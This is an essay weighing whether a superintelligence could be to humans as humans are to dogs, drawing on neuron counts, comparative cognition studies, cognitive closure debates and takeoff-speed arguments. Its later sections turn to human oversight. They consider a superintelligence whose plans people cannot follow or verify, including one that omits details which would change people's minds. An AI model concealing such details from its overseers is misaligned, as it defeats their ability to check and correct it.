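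Going from a dog's 528 million neurons to a chimpanzee's 8 billion takes about four doublings, and going from a chimpanzee to a human takes only one. Writing, science and control of the planet came with that last doubling, even though equal improvement from every doubling would put chimpanzees much further above dogs than humans are above chimpanzees. Either neurons bring increasing returns or something else contributed.

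People also differ from each other in neuron count about as much as the average person differs from a chimpanzee. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, another 2024 review, describes three studies of human brains, and in each the highest count was at least twice the lowest. Some of this spread may be measurement error, but nobody suggests that the people with the lowest counts thought like chimpanzees.

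### A new kind of thought

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that human and animal minds differ in kind, not just in degree as Darwin thought. According to the paper, many animals can perceive relations between things, but only humans can reason about relations between those relations. A child of four or five can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though nests and doghouses look nothing alike. "Dog is to human as human is to superintelligence" is the same type of analogy, so if the paper is right, no dog or ape could understand it.

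Animals seem to have matched humans on some tests of this ability. In one, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees a mixed pair, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, a gorilla, baboons and pigeons have passed some version of this test, which looks like an understanding of "same" and "different" as abstract ideas.

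Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without any such understanding, by judging how varied the first display looks and choosing another that looks about as varied. Their best evidence is an experiment by Joël Fagot and others with two baboons and two people. Both species learned to match displays of sixteen icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the first display to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they differed.

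Entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, explains this pattern. A display of identical icons has an entropy of zero, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but two different icons have only log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is much easier to confuse with zero. People in such experiments mostly treat any difference as "different". Two baboons are a small sample, and some apes have passed the test with pairs, though Penn and colleagues would answer that a finer sense of variety is enough to pass it. A more convincing test would resemble the nest and doghouse test, where sensing variety doesn't help.

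The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, writes that most of them vigorously opposed it and that several pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought the article might be too quick to dismiss what animals can do, although Penn and colleagues had relied on his experiments with pigeons.

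Some critics accepted the gap but denied that the article explained it. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that saying humans can represent higher-order relations only redescribes the difference. The linguist Derek Bickerton compared the explanation to the claim by Molière's doctor that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive property". I think this criticism is fair. It is also serious for an argument about superintelligence, because we can't tell whether the same thing could happen again if we know only what humans can do and not what made them able to do it.

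Penn and colleagues doubt that a bigger brain alone would explain the difference, partly because of LISA, a computer model of analogical reasoning that Holyoak helped build. LISA could handle relations between relations only after its designers added a second system on top of a simpler network. This argument looks weaker now that neural networks trained largely on text can win mathematics contests, although those networks learned from the writings of people who could already reason in this way.

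The dispute over degree and kind is also narrower than the article's title suggests. Penn and colleagues accept that all biological differences are ultimately ones of degree, and that the gap looks like a break largely because the species in between are extinct. But they claim that no other living species can do this kind of reasoning.

### Language

Bickerton himself attributed the difference between human and animal minds to words. Humans differ from other animals in both how they communicate and how they think, and he thought it very unlikely that two such large differences had arisen independently in a single line of apes. He suggested that an animal may store a leopard's appearance, sound and smell in separate parts of its brain, each with its own link to running away, with nothing joining them into one idea of a leopard. A word would join them and let the animal think about leopards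 when none was near. This is a conjecture, and Bickerton invited Penn and colleagues to produce evidence against it.

Gentner and Christie (2008) gave language and reasoning about relations equal importance. In their view, humans are born with an unusual capacity for such reasoning, and this capacity and language strengthen each other. Children use analogy to learn a language, which then gives them ways to express relations they might otherwise have missed.

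The psychologist David Premack first reported that only chimpanzees with language training could pass tests of sameness, which suggested that symbols made the difference. Later, three orangutans and a gorilla passed without that training, so apes do not need words for these tests. But if Penn and colleagues are right that a sense of variety is enough to pass them, the tests cannot show whether apes would need words for anything harder.

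Other replies attributed the difference to something outside the brain. Louise Barrett, a psychologist, suggested that people can picture a Venn diagram only because someone first drew one. If so, the brains of humans and other animals might work in quite similar ways, with humans gaining most of their advantage from the things they build and write down. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, likewise asked whether external systems of symbols had produced the gap between humans and other animals.

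### Culture, and a test of children and apes

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has argued that the human advantage comes mostly from learning from other people. He and Hannes Rakoczy wrote in 2003 that if a child survived alone on a desert island until adulthood, its mental skills would not differ much from those of other great apes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a similar view, citing European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived well for generations. The explorers were as intelligent as the locals but had not inherited their knowledge of what to eat and how to prepare it.

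*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea on children too young to have been influenced by school. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better at every task. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from each other, young children should at first be ahead only on social tasks.

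The team, which included Tomasello, tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care center in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did the same sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours in total. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of hidden rewards, compare quantities, and work out causes and how to use tools. In the social tasks, they had to learn from a demonstration, understand and produce gestures, and follow another person's gaze and intentions. The table gives the share of correct responses.

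| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones, as the cultural explanation predicts.

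The chimpanzees and children had nearly identical scores for causality overall, but opposite results on different tasks. The chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% to the children's 23%). They were also better at adding quantities and at following rewards that changed places. But each participant had only one try with the stick, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so this result is little evidence of how apes compare with human adults. The children did better when they had to infer a hidden cause before acting, for example from the noise a hidden reward made (85% to 61%). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the real human specialty may therefore be understanding causes that nobody can see, such as other people's thoughts. Penn and colleagues make almost the same claim.

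Much of the social gap comes from one task, social learning, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%, and the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20.

de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, written with Andrew Whiten, objected that the apes were at a disadvantage. Members of another species tested them, they were alone and confined, and they got no spoken instructions, while each child sat with a parent. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences applied equally to the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did as well as the children. Only the use of human testers could have hurt the apes on social tasks in particular, and the one earlier study that compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. The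 children were also shyer with the testers than the apes were.

The reply also explained that apes learn from watching others but often prefer to solve a problem their own way, while children tend to copy the exact method. A social learning score of 10% therefore partly reflects a preference. That preference could still matter a great deal, because someone who copies exactly can pass on a good method without knowing why it works.

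Later research has narrowed the social gap. Tomasello (2018) writes that early studies led him to conclude that chimpanzees copy results while children copy actions, but that further work required softening this claim. According to the 2020 review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look where someone wrongly believes an object is, even when the chimpanzees know it is gone. They also direct information to group members who lack it.

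Researchers have since given all or part of the test battery to ten other primate species and four kinds of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes. These monkeys have only 1 to 3 billion cortical neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens also do about as well as apes. Either the number of cortical neurons matters less than Herculano-Houzel believes, or the battery does not test whatever apes use their extra neurons for.

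Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Yet a chimpanzee has about fifteen times as many cortical neurons as a dog. People have bred dogs to live with humans, and dogs seem to have become good at reading human behavior. So even the familiar ordering of dog, ape and human depends on the task. A 2026 review, *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, says it is not meaningful to call large-brained primates, including humans, uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals.

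Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because other animals raised by humans do not develop human-level intelligence. Tomasello and Call (2008) mention evidence that apes raised by people have more mental skills than wild ones, but no such ape has learned algebra. Humans must be born with some ability to absorb culture that apes lack. Herrmann and colleagues agree, and hypothesize that this ability is social.

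Culture may also have improved brains. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two species in zoos, where they lived in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. If intelligence is more useful to animals that can learn from others, evolution will favor it in them, and the effects of brains and culture become very hard to separate.

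### Could the cause act again?

If humans are more intelligent because they have more neurons, there is no obvious reason why even more neurons would not help. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that other apes could not get enough energy to support more neurons, and that human ancestors somehow overcame this limit. A limit set by food applies to bears, apes and people, but not to a machine that runs on electricity. The analogy needs a shared cause of this kind, and this one supports the conclusion that abilities beyond the human level are possible. It does not show how much another doubling of neurons would add, since the four doublings between dogs and chimpanzees seem to have changed less than the single doubling between chimpanzees and humans.

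If humans crossed a threshold, such as the ability to reason about relations between relations, it doesn't follow that there is a second one. A person who learns to read gains enormously, but after that can only read faster or read more. Whether human understanding has crossed the last threshold of this kind is a separate dispute about universality.

A machine could still be more intelligent than humans without crossing a second threshold. Penn and colleagues say that human minds only approximate a perfect reasoner about relations because they have limited processing capacity and inherited biases. A machine without those limits might follow an argument with hundreds of interlocking parts, which no person could keep in mind at once. On this account, it would be far better than people at something they can already do, which is a different kind of gap from the one between dogs and humans.

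If culture made the difference, much of the gap between a dog and a human comes from the thousands of years of other people's discoveries that the human has inherited, rather than from abilities a human would have alone. Developers already train AI systems on a large part of that inheritance, so a machine cannot gain that part again.

A superintelligence could gain an advantage by sharing knowledge much better than people do. A medical student needs years to learn what her teachers know, and most of a surgeon's manual skill is lost when the surgeon dies. Developers can copy a trained AI system exactly, including everything it has learned, run thousands of copies at once, and use what one copy discovers to train the rest. The group could outdo any group of people even if no single copy thought better than a person. Bostrom calls such a group a collective superintelligence. Someone who believes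 the cultural explanation would therefore expect the room for improvement over humans to lie mainly in copying and sharing, and would not expect a test of one machine against one person to reveal it.

### Chimpanzees in the debate about AI

Human brains have much the same parts as those of other apes, yet only humans have been to the moon. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky took this as a sign that modest changes to a mind's design can greatly increase its power. Hanson gave more credit to humans' ability to share discoveries, which lets improvements accumulate across a society.

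Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different answer in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. As *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes it, evolution selects for fitness, and greater intelligence is at most a side effect. The way chimpanzees live hardly rewards making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so evolution did not select for these abilities. Simple changes may well have existed that would have made chimpanzees much better at them, but there was no selection pressure to produce those changes sooner. AI developers want useful abilities from the start and would probably make the simple improvements as they went along. Their machines would then improve steadily, without a long period at the chimpanzee's level followed by a leap.

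*Continuing the takeoffs debate* develops this argument by separating general skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language and teaching. Chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. No nonhuman animal has even a simple human-like language, including parrots, which can form words perfectly well. Culture may have been hard to evolve, or it may have been easy but of little use to earlier animals.

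A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought that simple changes must have existed, since humans did evolve from apes. The more important question was whether AI developers would overlook such changes. If they might, a sudden jump is still possible even though they are looking for useful abilities. Evidence from chimpanzees cannot answer this question, because the answer depends on how thoroughly developers search. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay again in 2021, disagreeing mainly about what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence.

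Christiano's argument is about speed, but it also strengthens the case that intelligence can exceed the human level. Modern science is only a few centuries old, far too recent for evolution to have adapted human brains to it. People do physics with brains that evolved for finding food, raising children and getting along with neighbors. If chimpanzees are bad at science because they weren't selected for it, then humans are probably also much worse at it than a mind designed or trained for it could be.

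### Do humans sit at a limit?

All of this is compatible with human intelligence being the highest possible. Chalmers doubts that humans are near the physical limits of intelligence, and adds that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit so recently.

A more modest suggestion is that humans are at a local maximum: any small change to a human-like mind might make it worse, even if much better minds are possible. Chalmers gives two reasons to doubt that this would stop AI. Minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible routes to improvement. And designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a very different design without going through worse ones in between.

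Chalmers considers diminishing returns a more serious obstacle. Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that this machine builds one 5% more intelligent than itself, and that each later gain is half the previous one. The gains never stop, but they compound to only about 21%. Even if much greater intelligence were possible, this process would never reach it. Chalmers thinks it more likely that a 10% gain would lead to breakthroughs that make the next generation's gain larger, though he presents this as plausible rather than proven.

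The history of brains gives him some support, because the last doubling of cortical neurons coincided with by far the largest change in what any species could do. But this happened in only one line of apes. If culture caused most of that change, the gain came mainly from the ability to learn from others, and the returns to a better brain on its own may have been diminishing all along.

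## Whether some truths are beyond human understanding

A dog might fail to understand a legal will because it thinks too slowly, or because it cannot think the right kind of thought. Vinge separated these possibilities by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours. The dog would presumably still think about food, smells and other dogs, and few people would expect it to arrive at a theorem.

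Many people extend this result to themselves:

1. A dog cannot grasp quantum theory, however fast it thinks.
2. Human brains, like dogs' brains, are finite organs that evolved to keep animals alive.
3. So some truths are probably closed to humans too.

The astronomer Martin Rees has often argued that some truths may be beyond human understanding. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, Rees (2014) wrote that the human intellect "may hit the buffers". In an essay republished by Brewminate, he suggested that physical reality might involve concepts that people are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism, and that some insights might come only with a post-human intelligence.

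Everyone agrees that human minds have limits. The dispute is over whether any of these limits put some truths permanently out of reach, since a limit may only slow a mind down. A slow van can eventually get to every town on the road network, but no amount of driving will get it to an island.

### Rats, monkeys and nine-year-olds

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans can grasp electrons, which monkeys cannot. The limit has to lie in the mind itself. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe isn't cognitive closure, because any other mind in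 the same place would be no better off.

McGinn also describes how closure could work. Suppose a mind could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived, as David Hume thought human minds do. It could see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, because it cannot perceive atoms. Rust would puzzle it forever, although there is nothing mysterious about rust itself. McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain must explain why it produces experiences, but that people cannot form the concept of that property. When they look inward, they find the experience but not how it depends on the brain.

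Dennett (1991) objected to the monkey analogy in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness. He argued that a monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit", whereas humans do understand the questions about consciousness. He asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

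This is a good objection to McGinn, who relies heavily on how baffling consciousness seems, but it is less effective against Rees. If some truths are as far beyond humans as electrons are beyond monkeys, nobody will feel baffled by them, because nobody will think to ask about them.

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, considers it a truism that human understanding has limits. He distinguishes problems, which lie within the range of human minds, from mysteries, which do not. Rats can learn many mazes, but no amount of training will teach them one that requires turning at the prime-numbered junctions, because they have no concept of a prime. The genes that enable humans to grow arms also prevent them from growing wings, and Chomsky expects mental abilities to follow the same pattern. A differently built intelligence might find human mysteries simple.

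One reply, suggested by one of Chomsky's own examples, is that a species that lacks an ability may still find another way to do the same job. Humans lack the navigational instincts of ants and bees, but he notes that they can sometimes match these feats with instruments. Humans also lack wings, but they can fly in aircraft.

Rats, dogs and monkeys also lack language, so a critic can say that language makes the difference and humans already have it. Thomas Nagel avoided this reply in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by comparing people with people. In his argument, as Edward (2009) explains it in *Nagel on Conceivability*, people with a permanent mental age of nine can talk but will never conceive of some things that Nagel can. There could also be beings as far above Nagel as he is above these people, and they might conceive of things he never could.

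Edward objects that this only explains why closure is intuitive and doesn't answer philosophers who think they have reasons to reject it. But he gives a better example. A child who knows how to play chess sees someone resign and asks why. The players explain on the board that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, but the child cannot follow. They find that the child can follow simpler cases but will never be able to follow one like this. The child already has every concept in the explanation, such as a king and a move, so the problem cannot be a missing concept. Although the example is hypothetical, it is close to what Dennett asked for, because the child understands the question but not the answer.

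### Deutsch's reply to Rees

Rees compared humans who cannot grasp some aspect of reality with a chimpanzee that cannot understand quantum theory. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, replied in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that if humans lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no tool could supply, he argued, part of the world is inexplicable, and believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural. He concluded that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain.

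In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked what this implies for AI. Deutsch said a generally intelligent AI would have the same range of thought as a human. It could be faster or have more memory, but people could use the same technology to catch up. On this view, no superintelligence could be to humans as humans are to dogs.

Deutsch's argument has four premises:

1. A brain can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
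2. People can add speed and memory when they need more.
3. Humans already have a completely general ability to create explanations.
4. If humans could not understand something even with these advantages, it would have no explanation at all.

### Speed and memory

A universal computer, in the mathematical sense, can run every possible program only because it has unlimited memory. No brain has unlimited memory, and more speed can't make up for that. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. With three bits it has eight, so if it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat the same cycle. Vinge thought that an immortal mind whose capacity didn't keep growing would similarly end up repeating its thoughts, like a tape loop, within a few thousand years.

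Deutsch accepts that time and memory are limited. He told Patel that no computer could simulate the whole universe, because it would run out of both, but he distinguishes this from being unable to run a certain kind of program. The theory of computation depends on that distinction, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know what a machine has just done. Suppose a computer finds a proof with a hundred billion steps, each simple enough for a schoolchild to understand. A person who read one step a second without sleeping would need more than three thousand years to finish, so nobody will ever follow the whole proof unless someone finds a shorter one.

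Memory outside the head also helps only if the results are in pieces small enough to think about. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Einstein could write down a long calculation, forget the details and go on reasoning from the result. But Edward's child still cannot follow the explanation, even with a chessboard that records the position perfectly.

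Deutsch would therefore also add speed and memory to the brain. A teenager understands many things that no one could have explained to the same person at five, and an adult with an improved brain might likewise come to understand things that baffle everyone now. But Nagel's claim was about minds roughly like his own. On Edward's reading, someone whose mental abilities had improved dramatically would no longer be one of "us" in Nagel's sense. So Nagel could be right that people as they are cannot understand some truths, even if Deutsch is right that they could become able to understand any of them.

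If we count what a creature could understand with a modified brain, quantum theory isn't beyond apes either. Deutsch told Patel that an ape could probably run a fully human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to create a person in such deficient hardware. Rees's example of a chimpanzee that can't understand quantum theory therefore works only if we rule out changes to its brain. If we rule them out for humans too, the possibility of future brain additions doesn't show that humans can understand everything.

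### Running a program and understanding it

A person can carry out a procedure without understanding it, so being able to run any program would not prove that a brain can understand everything. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for answering Chinese messages. By following the rules, this person sends out sensible replies without understanding a word.

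Some philosophers answer that the whole system, made up of the person, the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. If so, a human with enough notebooks could be part of a system that understands a theory, even though the human does not. This would be little help with a superintelligence, because someone who worked through its program by hand would be part of a system that understood the superintelligence's plan, but would be unable to tell anyone what the plan was.

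Deutsch separates the brain's hardware from its software, and credits the software with the ability to explain. Given that distinction, the mathematics of universal computers doesn't support him, because it concerns machines that run whatever programs someone gives them. An explainer has to create explanations, or at least take them in. A laptop, for example, may be powerful enough to run a perfect translation program without having one.

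Deutsch needs separate evidence that human software is completely general, and he cites the contrast with animals. Patel suggested that animals have a limited form of human creativity. His example was a cat that opens a door by jumping from a countertop onto the handle, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain sophisticated programs for coping with unfamiliar places, and that these involve no creativity. He argued that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making matters briefly worse to get free. He added that animals cannot tell stories, which he regards as the same kind of activity as explaining.

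Deutsch may be right that Vinge's fast dog would fail because it lacks a program, and Vinge would have no reason to disagree. But the thought experiment cannot show whether humans also lack one. A mind that can produce some explanations may not be able to produce all of them, and McGinn holds that the power to represent the world is "not all or nothing". Deutsch allows in his book that there could be several levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes that there are not.

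### People who cannot read a form

If all humans are universal explainers, anyone should be able to understand whatever the most intelligent people understand. Patel asked whether the village idiot could create the theory of quantum computing. He said 21–24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and that people at this level cannot find the expiry date on a driver's license or total a bank deposit slip.

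Deutsch answered that people who cannot read a license could, in principle, learn quantum computing. A few have brain damage that would need repair first, but he is sure that brain damage does not explain why a quarter of the population has this difficulty. He thinks the cause must be in their software, which includes what they have learned and what they want. He mentioned someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of his own relatives, however, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak when they had to migrate. He thinks people who cannot read a license are similarly living in another culture. Before they could learn quantum computing, they would have to learn much of the culture around it, including the habit of thinking in terms of logic.

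Patel found it simpler to suppose that these people have less mental ability, since they also tend to do worse on tests and take jobs that pay less. He added that the IQ scores of identical twins correlate at 0.8 even when different families raise them, about as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch answered that software can be genetic too, and that being genetic does not make it unchangeable. He also said the twins' scores might match because of something no researcher has measured. For example, IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that treatment might depend on some aspect of appearance that identical twins share. Patel objected that parents would then be unknowingly responding to a trait that researchers have failed to find.

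Deutsch's first answer is sound, because the correlation shows that growing up in different families made little difference to the twins but doesn't rule out that some kind of teaching could. His second answer is weak, because anyone can suppose an unmeasured cause whatever the evidence. Saying that people fail to learn because they don't want to enough has the same weakness, unless someone measures how much they want to learn before finding out whether they succeed. His relatives are weak evidence too, since nearly everyone learns at least one language.

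A better test would be to give willing adults many years of excellent teaching and see whether some of them get permanently stuck, as Edward's child does. If none did, Deutsch's case would be much stronger. If some did, people who share a language and a basic brain design would differ in what they can ever understand, and it would be a strange coincidence if the most able people alive had no such limit.

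### Explicable to whom?

Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural assumes the point in dispute, that anything a mind could explain, it could explain to humans. Prime numbers are beyond rats but are not supernatural, and McGinn believes that consciousness likewise has an entirely natural explanation that humans cannot grasp.

In a direct reply to Deutsch, Chomsky writes that the search for better explanations may well be infinite and still have limits, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek. Dennett used the infinity of language to argue the opposite. He reasoned that if people can understand every sentence of their language, they can surely understand the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. But Edward's child knows all the words in the explanation of the checkmate and still cannot follow it.

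In the interview Deutsch also argued, more convincingly, that a claim that something is impossible is worth believing only if it comes with an explanation of why. Anyone can declare an unsolved problem insoluble, just as anyone can suggest that a robot has secretly replaced the person they are talking to. Mathematicians have such an explanation for undecidable propositions, which no proof can settle either way. They proved that these propositions exist, rather than just saying it would be arrogant to expect to decide everything.

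Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) similarly argue in *The end of science?* that McGinn would need to know the nature of consciousness and of the human mind, and why the two don't match, to be sure that humans will never understand consciousness. By his own theory, nobody can know that much about consciousness.

These arguments make it very hard to establish that any particular truth is beyond human understanding. Such truths could still exist, since a monkey could not identify the truths beyond its understanding either.

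### Tools and other people

Boudry and colleagues also object that arguments for closure usually concern a single unaided brain. People cannot sense X-rays or radio waves directly, but they have built instruments that convert them into images or sounds. Similarly, no scientist could model the Earth's climate in their head, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. Dennett thinks an unaided brain probably could not even grasp long division.

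Other people also extend a person's mind. Detecting the Higgs boson, a particle, required huge machines and teams. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery, but Boudry and colleagues argue that physicists understand it collectively. They conclude that anyone who calls a problem permanently mysterious has to show that no possible combination of tools and people would help.

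The comparison with dogs fails here because a thousand people can use a library to learn a great deal that none of them knew before, whereas the same number of dogs would know no more about wills than one dog does.

Boudry and colleagues illustrate how badly a prediction of closure can go wrong by imagining alien anthropologists who visited Earth about 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, would never understand curved space-time unless their biology changed. Human brains have changed little since then, but people now use the theory of curved space-time to make satellite navigation accurate.

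This is good evidence against declaring a subject beyond human understanding just because our ancestors had no use for it, but much weaker evidence that humans can understand everything. The history of science is a record of problems that people noticed and solved, so a truth that no human could conceive of would not appear in it.

When understanding is spread across many people, there may be no one who understands the whole. Suppose a superintelligence designed a power station, and a thousand engineers each understood one part. Together they might be able to build it and keep it running, even if none of them knew what it was really for. To learn that, at least one of them would have to see how the parts fit together.

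### The case of quantum mechanics

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two kinds of understanding. Representational understanding is having a true theory of something, and psychological understanding is grasping a theory so that it makes sense. People can have either without the other. Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy is easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but Richard Feynman, one of the physicists who knew it best, said that nobody understands it. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn shows at most that people could not grasp the true theory of consciousness, and wrongly concludes that they could never find it.

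A simple experiment shows the difference. A half-silvered mirror lets half the light through and reflects the rest. With two of these and some ordinary mirrors, an experimenter can give a single photon (a particle of light) two routes to the same detector. If something blocks one route, the photon arrives a quarter of the time, because it has to go the right way at both half-silvered mirrors (½ × ½). Opening the second route ought to add another quarter. But if the experimenter adjusts the lengths of the routes correctly, the photon never reaches the detector.

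To predict this, physicists give each route an amplitude, a number that can be negative, then add the amplitudes of the open routes and square the total to get a probability. (In general amplitudes are complex numbers, but this example doesn't need them.) Each route has an amplitude of ½ or −½, depending on its length. One open route gives a probability of (½)² = ¼. Two open routes give (½ + ½)² = 1 if the signs match and (½ − ½)² = 0 if they are opposite.

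A student can learn this rule in a few minutes and get the right answers without knowing why opening a second route should stop the light. According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts often know roughly what to expect before they calculate, and sense that an answer is wrong before they can explain why. Experts develop this intuition partly through comparisons, for instance with water waves, which can also cancel each other out. Every comparison fails somewhere, and even experts always need the mathematics, but they understand much more than beginners do.

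Boudry and colleagues expect this to continue. They cite the philosopher Robert McCauley, who noted that quantum mechanics now seems just as absurd as people once found the ideas that the Earth moves, that tiny organisms kill people and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

Chomsky draws a much less hopeful lesson from the same history. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something only if they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on each other. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, and Newton himself called that idea a great absurdity. According to Chomsky, later physicists never made sense of it. He argues that they lowered their standards, settled for understanding their theories rather than the world, and got used to it.

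Both accounts fit some of the history, but people came to understand gravity better than Chomsky's version suggests. In Einstein's theory, a mass bends the space-time around it, and changes in that bending spread from place to place at the speed of light, so nothing has to act across a gap. The theory lacks the machinery that Galileo wanted, but it removed the action at a distance that Newton found absurd, so people did more than get used to the idea.

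### Understanding by degrees

Under McGinn's definition, a theory is either closed to a mind or open to it. The student, the expert and Feynman do not fit neatly into either category. Boudry and colleagues suggest that if human understanding has a limit, reaching it will be more like wading into a swamp than hitting a wall, with each step harder than the last but no particular step impossible. Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, also expected every advance in science to make the next one harder.

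If understanding comes in degrees, people may fail to understand a superintelligence even if Deutsch is right about everything. Imagine a machine that thinks exactly as people do but a million times faster. In one day it does more than 2,700 years of thinking. People could follow any part of this work, and might learn the main results in far less than 2,700 years. But if they needed twenty years to understand a plan that the machine carried out in a week, they would not understand it until long after it was done. This could happen even if humans are capable of understanding every truth. The dog is a poor illustration of this problem, because a dog would not understand the plan however much time it had.

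Even if Deutsch is wrong, partial understanding would still be possible. A patient who knows no biochemistry can understand that a pill lowers blood pressure, that it may cause dizziness and that most people who take it live longer. A dog at the solicitor's office understands nothing of the will, and nobody can explain it to the dog, which has no language. But a superintelligence could talk to people, write textbooks and answer questions, so they might understand the gist of a plan whose details were permanently beyond them. They would then depend on the superintelligence not to leave out a detail that would change their minds, as patients depend on their doctors.

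## Whether a weaker mind can check and guide a stronger one

A patient who cannot follow a doctor's reasoning can still check some of what the doctor says. If a pill is supposed to lower blood pressure, the patient can use a cuff to see whether it does. A dog at the vet can tell that the needle hurts, but it cannot find out whether the injection protected it from rabies. An analogy that puts people in the dog's position leaves out this difference. People can often check answers they could never have found themselves. If this remains true of a superintelligence's answers, people could rely on some of its work without being able to match it.

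### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk showing that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, and the story goes that he did it without a word. He worked out the number on the blackboard, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same result. Finding those two factors reportedly took him his Sundays for three years. Anyone in the audience could check them in an hour by long multiplication, without knowing how he had found them.

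The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors widens quickly as numbers grow. Someone who factors a 20-digit number by trying every possible divisor up to its square root may need ten billion divisions, and a 40-digit number may take ten billion times as many. Multiplying the factors to check them takes about 100 single-digit multiplications for the shorter number and 400 for the longer one. Mathematicians know much faster ways to factor, but on ordinary computers none of them is nearly as fast as multiplication for large numbers.

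Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard, so this gap could close. There is now a proof of this kind for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a method from an OpenAI model that multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, down from a previous record of about *n*^2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that outside researchers have since re-proved this result and that OpenAI has added a proof that no method can do better.

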